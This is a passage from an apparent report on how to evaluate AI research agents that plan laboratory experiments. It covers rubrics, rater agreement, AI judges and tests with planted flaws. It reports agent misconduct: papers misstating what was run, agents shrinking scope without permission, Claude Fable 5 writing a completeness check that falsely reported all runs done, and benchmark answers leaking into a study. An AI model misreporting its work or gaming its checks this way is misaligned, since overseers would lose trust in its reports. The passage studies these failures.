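The rubric should also include only conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, a software company's account of testing models on laboratory work, stresses separating idiosyncratic decisions from sound scientific reasoning. If a laboratory used one strain of mouse only because it already had a colony, the rubric shouldn't require that strain unless the brief mentions the colony. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by putting every condition into the task description, so no agent could fail for not guessing a hidden preference.

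### Yes-or-no items and graded scales

Yes-or-no items work well for necessary conditions. For example, two reviewers will usually agree on whether a plan includes animals that receive only the solvent, and if they disagree, the organisers know what to discuss. Novelty comes in degrees, so it needs a graded scale.

In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had scientists rate AI-generated hypotheses from 1 to 9 on three scales. Novelty measured how much the hypothesis added to the background given to the model. Feasibility measured to what extent someone could design a concrete experiment to test it. Probability measured how likely it was to be true, even without an experiment.

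Separate scores matter because one feature of an idea can raise some and lower others, and an average would hide this. When a hypothesis resembled the scientist's own, the scientist tended to rate it as more feasible and more probable but less novel.

The scientists also rated how willing they would be to adopt each idea. Each extra point they gave an idea for probability went with 0.31 points more willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. In Si and colleagues' study, by contrast, the computer scientists' overall scores closely followed how excited they were by the ideas. An overall score therefore depends on what the reviewers value. If funders want a single number, they should decide how much each criterion counts before the trial, rather than leave that to the reviewers.

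The organisers can score yes-or-no items by reporting the share of conditions that a plan meets, or they can require the plan to meet all of them. Under the second rule, even a planner who has a 98% chance of meeting each of 18 conditions, independently, meets all 18 only about 70% of the time (0.98^18 ≈ 0.70). Lee and colleagues therefore report results under both this rule and a looser one that requires 90% of the conditions. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench*, which describes a set of biology research tasks, gives both the average score and the percentage of tasks on which a model earns at least 70% of the credit, because an answer can be useful without being complete.

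### Flaws that nothing else can offset

With a percentage score, any item can make up for any other. A plan that meets 19 of 20 conditions but has no control group scores 95%, well above a 70% threshold, and could still waste the whole budget. The organisers should therefore name a few fatal flaws in advance, any one of which fails the plan. For an experiment in mice, these might be a missing control group, a dose known to be lethal, or a design whose result would look the same whether or not the hypothesis was true.

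The list of fatal flaws has to be short because reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly see each flaw in 3% of sound plans, about 14% of sound plans will fail with a list of five flaws and about 46% with a list of 20. It would be sensible for two reviewers to confirm a fatal flaw before it counts.

The invented trial should also compare how often each arm's plans have fatal flaws, because average scores can hide a difference in that rate. Suppose all 60 human plans score 3.7, while 54 of the agents' plans score 4.0 and the other six are useless and score 1.0. Both arms average 3.7, but a laboratory that pays for one of the agents' plans has a one in ten chance of getting nothing.

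### Measuring agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same answer. It can mislead when nearly every plan passes, because two raters who say "yes" to almost everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then:

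κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In this invented example, reviewers A and B decide whether each of 20 plans has adequate controls:

| Plans | Both yes | Both no | Only A yes | Only B yes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good | 16 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 85% | 0.32 |
| Mixed | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 85% | 0.70 |

For the mostly good plans, A says yes to 18 of the 20 (90%) and B to 17 (85%). By chance, they would both say yes in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of cases and both say no in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so p_e is 0.78. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32. For the mixed plans, chance agreement is only 0.50, so the same 85% agreement is much better evidence that the reviewers recognise the same faults.

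In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast when they reanalysed the papers that agents wrote for Into the Unknown. Two people classified 48 numerical claims from the papers and agreed on 93.8%, with a kappa of 0.89. Their kappa was 0.75 before one of them revised four labels that conflicted with the written rules. Two AI judges agreed on 81.2% of the items about research integrity, but their kappa was only 0.38.

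Plain kappa doesn't suit graded scores because it treats the disagreement between a 4 and a 5 as equal to that between a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more. Correlation doesn't detect a constant difference between reviewers, so a reviewer who always scores one point higher than a colleague still correlates perfectly with that colleague. Adding a point to every plan wouldn't affect the comparison between agents and human teams, but adding it only to the agents' plans would bias it.

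### Choosing the next experiment

LabBench, which Reilly and colleagues published in September 2026, tests planning with a rubric. (LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, is a different test.) Each of LabBench's 20 tasks withholds a decision that a real drug-discovery or genomics laboratory made, and the agent has to commit to a next step. Each task has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided, and biologists checked every task.

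Five agents, each working alone, attempted every task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria on average, with a 95% interval of 34% to 48%, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The weakest, Gemini 3.8 Flash, met 18.4%.

The agents were much better at interpreting earlier experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. This contrast is more informative than the headline score, which depends on how hard the tasks are, because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed too easily.

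In one task, a compound that kills cells strongly activated NF-κB, a protein that controls genes involved in inflammation and cell survival. Nobody had tested whether this activation killed the cells. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. Reilly and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra the task again with one added sentence: "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 of the 20 criteria.

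Reilly and colleagues tried such hints on five key decisions that every agent had got wrong, and GPT-6 Astra got all five right. Its scores on the whole tasks rose by 5 to 55 percentage points. The hints added no biology, so the researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably recall it.

That may be true, but the hints did add judgement. One reason to prefer an experiment is that it can distinguish a cause from a mere correlate, and senior scientists contribute much of their value by knowing which reasons matter. Whoever wrote the hints also knew the answers. Each hinted task ran only once, so some of the improvement could be luck. Running the tasks several more times with and without the hint would show how much.

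Of the 406 criteria, 182 were not met by any agent. The agents probably failed some of these because their models share a weakness, but others may reflect a laboratory's habits rather than good science. Giving the same records to outside biologists would help separate the two, because a criterion that good biologists also fail is a poor test of agents.

The shared failures also limit what a team could gain by pooling these agents' answers. Between them, the agents met 224 of the criteria, or 55%. A team that always adopted the correct member's answer would therefore score about 55%, compared with about 41% for the best agent alone. To do better, the team would have to use discussion to produce answers that no member had given.

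Gamow Labs, which makes LabBench, has a commercial interest in these results. In its announcement, the company offers to produce more such tasks at scale for partners, and low scores that improve with a little guidance help advertise that service. The company also wrote the tasks and the hints. This doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent group should repeat them.

### Fifteen open problems

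Into the Unknown, from October 2026, tests agents on a whole project rather than one decision. Each agent received a scientist's paper with its code and data, the proposed direction and the list of conditions, and had to run the computations and write a follow-up paper. Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, working alone and without a time limit. GPT-6 Astra judged the 135 submissions on integrity (whether the paper described the work truthfully), completeness (whether the required material was there) and sufficiency (whether the work met the scientist's standard).

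None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The table gives the number of submissions, out of 15, that passed each check for the four agents that came closest:

| Agent | Integrity, all conditions | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
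| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Every submission failed under the strict rule, in large part because of problems with records. Required files, such as a dated plan written before the final tests, were missing or inadequate in 128 submissions. Fewer submissions, 83, missed the scientific targets, but that is still a majority, so the scientists had good reason to be dissatisfied even apart from the records.

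Most of the integrity failures were less sinister than the term suggests. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe typical cases in which a paper claims 400 rounds of training but the logs show 320, or claims ten repeat runs but the agent did nine. They also examined 53 reported numbers that lacked proper support, and found that 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Such errors would still mislead a reader, but better record-keeping could prevent many of them.

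A plan has no results to misreport, so the 114 failures are a poor guide to the honesty of agents' plans. The agents' failure to follow their own plans is more relevant. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found that in 58 the agent had checked its work too leniently. In 34, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but carried on, and in 21 it reduced the scope without permission. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned experiments at two sizes but scheduled only one of them. It then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against the schedule instead of the plan, and the program reported that all 41 runs were complete.

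A team might do better if one member kept the original plan and checked the work against it. Into the Unknown cannot test that idea because it had no teams. It measured agents against a scientist's standard and had no human competitors, so it also cannot show how a human team would have done with the same brief.

### What scientists reward

Rubrics reduce the influence of a reviewer's taste but don't remove it. Bao and colleagues ran the largest study of that taste so far. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses about the problems in their own papers. Of the 112,101 scientists who received an invitation, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 supplied 25,139 complete sets of ratings.

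A language model first extracted the puzzle and the background from each paper, leaving out the paper's hypotheses. Then 26 models and research agents from 2024 and 2025, each working alone, proposed answers. Each scientist received five proposals that differed as much as possible, and had to pass a short test on the definitions before rating the proposals. The 6% who took part resembled the others in age, publications, citations and past use of AI, though they may have been more curious about AI's ideas.

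The scientists preferred ideas like their own. Bao and colleagues measured how similar in meaning each proposal was to the scientist's own hypothesis, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Willingness to adopt the idea was about 0.13 points higher for each 0.1 increase in similarity, even after controlling for the idea's ratings on novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues describe this as a bias, but part of it could be knowledge, because the scientists had usually tested their own hypotheses and might have known that a similar idea was right.

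Either explanation is a reason for a planning trial not to rely on reviewers who all favour the same approach. Before reviewers read any plans, organisers could ask each of them how they would tackle the problem, and later check whether the reviewers gave higher scores to plans like their own.

Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas, although they didn't rate their quality lower. A rubric should therefore have reviewers score a plan's quality, not whether they would pursue it themselves.

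The human authors seldom proposed null hypotheses, which state that an effect or relationship does not exist, and every model proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues counted them with software that was 99.5% accurate on test examples, but even a small error rate can distort the count of something so rare. If models do neglect null results, a rubric can compensate by requiring each plan to state what the laboratory will conclude and do next if the expected effect does not appear.

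The study is better evidence about raters than about whether agents can replace experts, because the scientists rated short hypotheses, not research plans, and had no human proposals for comparison.

### If experts agree only 61% of the time

To measure the consistency of human judgement, Bao and colleagues used peer reviews of 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences. They took pairs of papers that one reviewer had scored differently and checked whether another reviewer ranked the pair in the same order. The reviewers agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

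This figure does not come from the scientists in the survey. Most of the conferences were in computing, and the two papers in a pair usually had different reviewers, some stricter than others. Two people who read the same two papers would probably agree more often. It's still worth working out what 61% would mean for a planning trial.

Suppose that one plan in each pair is really better and that every reviewer picks it with the same probability q, independently of the others. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

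q² + (1 − q)² = 0.61, so q ≈ 0.73

A single reviewer would then prefer the worse plan about a quarter of the time. Even a judge that always picked the better plan would match a given reviewer only 73% of the time, so 73%, not 100%, is a perfect score for an AI judge tested against individual reviewers. A majority vote of three reviewers would pick the better plan 83% of the time, a vote of five 88%, and a vote of nine 94%.

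Those gains depend on the reviewers making different mistakes. If they all like familiar ideas, nine of them will make much the same mistakes as one. Reviewers can also disagree without either being mistaken, because one expert may reasonably accept a risk that another would avoid. Adding reviewers can't settle these disagreements, so the funders have to decide how much risk they want and state it in the brief.

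### When an AI judge is usable

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a language model to score plans instead. Bao and colleagues tested three AI judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. The judges had the same definitions and scales as the scientists, but no judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any scale. The judges' scores therefore accounted for at most about 12% (0.35 squared) of the variation in the scientists' scores. Human ratings are noisy, so no judge could have come close to 100%, but 12% is very low. The judges gave almost everything a middling to good score, and encouraging them to use the extremes made little difference.

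The AI judges did better when they compared two ideas directly. In these comparisons, o4-mini Deep Research matched the scientists' preferences 59% to 61% of the time, compared with 41% to 55% when the researchers derived its choices from separate scores. But the judges' choices often changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

Training on experts' ratings improved the results further. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on pairs of ideas that the same scientist had rated. In biology, the trained model predicted the scientist's preference 69% of the time for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. Three leading models that other groups had trained to predict general human preferences scored between 47% and 55% across all fields. However, a version trained only on chemistry, which had few ratings, scored just 48% for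 feasibility.

Bao and colleagues trained a judge that predicted how one person ranked two ideas. This is easier than matching scores that different people gave to different papers. The judge therefore isn't more reliable than a human expert just because, as they note, it exceeds the 61% agreement between human reviewers. A judge trained this way may also learn the scientists' preference for ideas like their own.

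Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, report higher accuracy on a different task. Their judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same field and year, and predicts which has more citations. Their best trained judge was right 83% of the time, and GPT-5.4 reached 82% without special training, though it may have memorised some of the papers. The two papers in each pair had clearly different citation counts, and citations often reflect how popular a topic is. In a planning trial, both sides write about the same problem, so recognising popular topics would be of little help to a judge.

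AI judges are more reliable on narrow questions with written conditions. To validate the judge for Into the Unknown, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to criticise AI-written papers on their own problems, without knowing which model had written each one. The rubric-based judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal. Among the comments that the rubric covered, the judge agreed with 80% to 83% of those about major weaknesses, but only 64% to 69% of those about scientific quality. Because the comparison used criticisms, a judge that failed papers too readily would also have scored well.

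Such a judge can miss a weakness that a scientist notices. In one case, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had rated the same discussion as substantive because the paper compared its method with several others.

The choice of judge also affects the result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same rubric and instructions but different agent software. It passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Claude Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards agents from its own developer, Anthropic, but the difference between developers could be due to chance. Both judges ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI's, Anthropic's and those with downloadable weights) in the same order. An AI judge may therefore rank systems usefully even when its pass rates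 are unreliable, but a non-inferiority trial needs more than a ranking.

A judge can also have high overall accuracy and still miss many faults. In another test, Claude Opus 5.5 checked numerical claims against the agents' files. It accepted 95% of the claims that people had found supported, but also 19 of the 53 that people had found unsupported. A judge with that record would be a poor final check for fatal flaws. Validation should report separately how often a judge passes a bad plan and how often it fails a good one.

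On this evidence, an AI judge is usable for yes-or-no conditions once people have checked it on similar plans. They need to check it on human and AI plans separately, because AI reviewers in the physics study favoured AI plans by about a point. Human reviewers still need to judge novelty, likely truth and overall merit, although an AI judge can reduce the number of plans they have to read.

For example, suppose an AI judge scores all 60 plans in each arm of the invented trial, and human reviewers score a random 20 from each. The judge gives the agents' plans an average of 4.4 and the human plans 3.6. On the plans scored by both, the reviewers average 0.9 points lower than the judge for the agents' plans and 0.1 lower for the human plans. Subtracting these differences gives both arms an average of 3.5, so the agents' lead disappears. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in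 both corrections. If the judge's errors vary a lot from plan to plan, 20 human scores per arm will be too few to show non-inferiority.

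## Checking the scientific reasoning

A plan can earn a good score even if the discussion behind it was poor. A team might include the usual control groups because most published plans have them, without working out what each one is for. The laboratory would discover this only when the first result was a surprise and somebody had to decide what to change. Kirgis and colleagues' agents made sensible proposals but failed at that point. Organisers therefore need to test a team's reasoning as well as its plan.

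### What sound reasoning requires

Suppose that a drug shrinks tumours in mice and a laboratory wants to know why. The drug may activate T cells, which are immune cells that can kill tumour cells, or it may kill the tumour cells directly. An agent team proposes to use ordinary mice and mice bred without T cells. Half of each kind would get the drug and half only the solvent. The two hypotheses make these predictions:

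| If the drug works through | Ordinary mice | Mice without T cells |
|---|---|---|
| T cells | Tumours shrink | No effect |
| Direct killing | Tumours shrink | Tumours shrink |

Only the mice without T cells can separate the hypotheses. Repeating the experiment in ordinary mice would produce more results that fit both.

People often choose tests that cannot prove them wrong. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, volunteers learn that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and propose other triples to find the rule. Someone who suspects "each number rises by two" tends to try 8-10-12, which also fits the real rule, "any rising numbers". Trying 1-2-3 would expose the mistake. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies the same habit in language models by letting them choose which evidence to collect.

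Rival hypotheses and predictions that separate them are two of six things that sound planning requires. Each one suggests a test:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Rival hypotheses | Does the plan cover the main alternatives that outside experts listed beforehand? |
| Predictions that tell them apart | Can a reader who sees only a made-up result say which hypothesis it favours? |
| Suitable controls | Does the team object when a necessary control group is missing? |
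| Confounders (other differences between groups that could explain the result) | Does the team notice that the treated mice are younger? |
| Revision on new evidence | Does the plan change when a decisive fact changes? |
| Stated uncertainty | Does the team call an inconclusive pilot result inconclusive? |

For the last test, the file could report that tumours were 20% smaller with the drug, with a 95% interval from 45% smaller to 5% larger. A team fails if it concludes that the drug does not work or if it treats the 20% reduction as established.

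Some researchers want to build these requirements into the agents' work. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that agents should mainly look for ways a claim could fail, because agents can easily produce analyses that support it. *EvoSCM* (2026) describes software that keeps several competing causal models and chooses experiments for which the models predict different results. The software explained and predicted results more accurately than the agents it was compared with.

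### Planting a flaw

To plant a flaw, an organiser edits a sound plan and asks the team to review it. In the mouse plan, the edit could be one reasonable-sounding sentence: "To save animals, both drug groups will share one solvent group of ordinary mice." Tumours may grow faster in mice without T cells, whether or not they get the drug. If those mice have no solvent group of their own, the faster growth could hide a real effect of the drug.

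The team also has to review the original plan, or a critic who objects to everything would appear perfect. A simple score takes both into account:

score = share of flawed plans where the team names the flaw − share of sound plans where it raises the same objection

A team that names the flaw in 16 of 20 flawed plans and wrongly raises it in 4 of 20 sound ones scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A critic who always objects scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one who never objects also scores 0. The team may also find real faults the organiser missed, so an expert should judge its other objections separately.

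Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, show how much the sound plans matter. They asked 12 single models to judge 1,099 proposals, which they had extracted from machine learning papers without the results. Peer reviewers' scores for soundness determined which proposals counted as weak or sound. A standard prompt asked for an assessment, and a strict one told the model to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The last column applies the same subtraction to the rejection rates:

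| Model and prompt | Weak proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12, standard | 26.0% | 8.2% | 17.8 |
| Average of 12, strict | 80.1% | 63.8% | 16.3 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 64.6% | 25.4% | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 28.2% | 2.8% | 25.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 72.2% | 33.6% | 38.6 |

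On average, the strict prompt made the models reject far more proposals but didn't make them better at telling weak ones from sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Claude Opus 4.6 did get better at distinguishing the two. Because the effect varied between models, an organiser who wants a harsh critic has to test the prompt on the model that will use it.

The peer reviewers had seen the full papers, including results the models could not see. Ho and colleagues therefore had researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers considered unsound.

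Planted flaws should also vary in severity. When Ho and colleagues rewrote 100 sound proposals so that the experiments badly mismatched the hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A team could pass a test containing only flaws this severe and still miss the shared solvent group.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can detect subtler flaws. It uses 1,858 pairs, each with an original and a flawed version of an experiment reconstructed from a published machine learning paper. The typical edit changed 2% of the text. A model had to choose the sounder design twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if it was right both times, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of the pairs, and Claude Fable 5 on 79.6% of those it agreed to answer.

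These scores are better than they look, because Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that were easy for other models. They also estimate from human checks that only 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw, so even a perfect judge would probably miss some. However, a reviewer of research plans rarely has a flawless version to compare against. When the models scored each design separately, Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of a sample of 1,000 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

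When models chose flawed designs, their explanations often identified the relevant issue but excused it because the design was more specific, followed common practice or openly disclosed the problem. Sometimes the explanations repeated the flawed design's justification, which in the mouse plan would be "to save animals". Telling a model that one of the designs had a flaw improved its accuracy. Asking a team's critic to find the worst flaw might therefore work better than asking for general comments, though Ho and colleagues' results suggest that it would also increase false alarms.

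Neither study tested teams. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested one by planting 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The multi-agent reviewer, Skepthical, found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. It made more model calls than a single GPT-5.5 reviewer with concise instructions and used models from three companies, but its results were not significantly different from the single reviewer's 68.9% and 76.1%. Only 2.8% of Skepthical's objections to astrophysics papers without planted errors were clearly false, and 4.0% in machine learning.

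The planted errors included wrong signs in equations, inconsistent numbers and misquoted sources, but no missing controls. Results on these errors therefore give little evidence of whether a team of agents would find the fault in the mouse plan.

A program can catch some faults more reliably than an AI reviewer can. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a fixed set of checks caught all 553 faults that the researchers planted in recorded evidence, while two AI judges caught 61.8% and 57.7%. Neither the checks nor the judges raised a false alarm on 19 valid controls. The faults came from only two papers and one engineering tool, but the result suggests splitting the work between programs and agents. For example, a program can check whether the group sizes in a plan add up to the number of mice ordered, while the agents consider whether those are the right groups.

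### Changing a decisive fact

A team that finds flaws in other people's plans may still ignore the evidence in its own file. To test this, the organiser changes a fact that should affect the plan. Suppose the file for the mouse project reports that the drug did not kill tumour cells in a dish, which makes direct killing less likely. The organiser then prepares three more versions:

- The same fact in different words. The plan should stay essentially the same.
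- No result from the dish. The plan should add that experiment or treat both explanations as equally open.
- A report that the drug killed most of the cells, at a concentration it also reaches in the mice. The plan should test direct killing first.

The team plans from each version several times, because its plans will vary even when the file doesn't. The rewording measures that ordinary variation.

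Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, applied this method to data analysis by single agents. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells and edited the data to preserve, remove or reverse the evidence for the answer. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data.

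Zhang and Li then counted an answer as grounded in evidence only if the agent also reacted when the evidence was removed and followed the new evidence when it was reversed. By that standard, the Claude agents' score fell from 95% to 41%. In one run, the agent had to name the gene that identifies cells lining blood vessels, using data that didn't include that gene. It noted that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

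Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of the problem. On ten questions about genes, the agents followed reversed evidence in 58% of runs, but in 93% when Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but often answered from prior knowledge instead. A scientist might also distrust a result that contradicts established biology, but would be expected to say so. In most runs where the agents kept the old answer, they did not mention the conflict.

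The multiple-choice format made it easy to answer by elimination, which a planner cannot do. In Wan and Zhu's altered laboratories, agents ran experiments instead of choosing from a list, and their conclusions usually followed the new facts. A planning test should still include some facts that contradict what the field expects, since an agent is most likely to ignore those.

The organiser also needs a separate marking scheme for each version of the file. When Zhang and Li gave AI judges the agents' analyses along with the original answer key, the judges usually gave lower scores to runs that followed the reversed evidence than to runs that ignored it.

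### Do agents revise their beliefs?

The largest study of how science agents handle evidence is less encouraging than Wan and Zhu's. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran single agents more than 25,000 times in eight fields. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating a material. Others required the agent to test hypotheses, for example by adding chemicals to a solution to identify the metals in it.

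A language model then labelled the steps in a sample of the agents' transcripts as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments. In 68% of the transcripts, the agent gathered evidence but went on without using it. In 71%, it never updated a belief, and in only 26% it revised one because a test had contradicted it. In 7%, several independent tests supported the same hypothesis.

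These averages probably exaggerate the problem for planning, because an agent that follows a set procedure may have no belief to revise. The rate of unused evidence was 82% on procedural tasks and 60% on hypothesis-testing tasks. But 60% is still high, and 63% of the transcripts from hypothesis-testing tasks contained a claim that the agent never tested.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all now well behind the best models. Differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that the researchers could explain, and the software around the model accounted for 1.5%. Newer models may therefore do better. Both kinds of software ran a single agent, so the 1.5% does not rule out a benefit from a team with a good critic.

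Software can at least make changes of belief visible. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent told to plan its work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicitly updating its beliefs. The paper proposes recording every change of belief with the evidence for it. In the mouse project, the team could start by giving the T-cell hypothesis a probability of 60%, and would have to enter a new probability and the reason for it after each result.

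### Why a transcript is not enough

Transcripts cannot show for certain how a team of agents reached its plan, because an agent may change its conclusions without writing that down, or write that it has changed them and not act on it. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) reports that transcripts are also usually too long for people to review, and cites evidence that models' written reasoning can omit biases that influenced the answer.

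Zhang and Li give a more basic reason. Two agents could produce identical transcripts from the same file even though only one would have changed its answer if the data had been different. Anyone who reads only the transcript must judge both agents the same, however carefully they read. To tell them apart, someone has to change the data and run both again.

A team's transcript is slightly more informative, because later agents read the earlier messages. But it doesn't show which messages affected the plan, and the principal investigator agent might have written the same plan without the meeting.

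### Removing a specialist

Suppose the simulated immunologist suggested using mice without T cells. To find out whether the plan depended on that agent, the organiser reruns the meeting from just before the immunologist first spoke, giving its turns to an agent with no speciality. Deleting the immunologist's messages from the finished transcript would not be enough, because other agents may have repeated the idea.

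The organiser repeats the meeting, say 20 times with the immunologist agent and 20 times without it. If mice without T cells appear in 18 of the plans with the immunologist and 17 of those without, the team did not need the immunologist for this decision, probably because another agent running on the same model suggested them. If the mice appear in only 5 of the plans without the immunologist, its contribution mattered. It may have made the plans worse, so reviewers also need to compare the quality of the two sets.

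Nobody seems to have published this test on research plans, but two studies of other kinds of discussion come close. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026), five agents discuss health policy for 20 rounds and record their preferences among three options after every turn. The researchers can check whether a change in the transcript later affects those preferences or only produces text that the agents never use. A planning team could record its probability for each hypothesis in the same way.

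In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual facts instead. They divided the facts about an ethical dilemma or a news topic among several agents, marked those that could change the judgement, and checked which of these the agents still mentioned after three rounds of discussion. Teams using GPT-4.1 lost up to 72% of these critical facts, while teams using the newer Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost between 22% and 38%.

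The agents may not have forgotten some of those facts, because they might stop repeating a point that everyone accepts. But in planning, a fact that drops out of the discussion may also be missing from the final summary. An organiser could give the immunologist one fact that no other agent has, such as an infection in the colony of mice without T cells, and check whether the final plan takes it into account.

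### A society of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint from November 2026, tested agents' reasoning on a much larger scale. Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors wrote it, according to Torres (2026) in No. 036 of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*. Maier (2026) describes the experiment in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents belonging to 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. They wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

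People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, and the agents did the coding and writing. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments were on small language models with downloadable weights, so other agents could check a result by running the code.

In the first laboratory, a surprising 20 of 62 agents publicly withdrew or amended their own claims before publication. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Bao and colleagues found that models rarely propose null hypotheses, but these agents readily reported negative results once such results earned the same credit as positive ones.

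They were much worse at interpreting those results. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% presented a non-significant difference as proof that no effect existed. A planning team that makes this mistake could abandon a useful drug after a pilot study too small to detect its effect. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

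One laboratory founded a journal with AI referees, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. Their score by the formula for planted flaws is 0.69 − 0.63 = 0.06. If half of all drafts were flawed, such an objection would raise the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 52% (11/21).

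Some of the repeated objections may have been fair. Maier explains that the corrected versions disclosed the limitation, but disclosing a weakness doesn't remove it. The journal's agent editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The models that Ebadian and colleagues tested sometimes made the opposite mistake and accepted a flaw because the design disclosed it. A test with planted flaws should therefore include three versions of each plan, with the flaw hidden, disclosed or repaired.

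Checks improved when agents ran the code. While the referees were offline, the editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up instead. After the editor's warning, another agent audited its own study, found that benchmark answers had leaked, and withdrew the study. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

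A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases (49%) and minor ones in 24 of 120 (20%). The criticisms were often justified, but it took testing to find out which. A research plan has no results to reanalyse, but a program can simulate them. If a critic says that the groups of mice are too small, the team can generate artificial datasets in which the drug works and count how often the planned analysis detects the effect.

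The preprint also compared 202 of the agents' studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the papers on a 10-point scale without seeing who had written them. The agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigour and 2.08 higher for matching claims to evidence. The human papers scored 0.39 higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans'. But the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. This suggests that the advantage came from good procedure rather than a general strength of agents. The ratings are also doubtful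 because 21 configurations of text-only AI judges in the same project failed a basic test with scrambled text.

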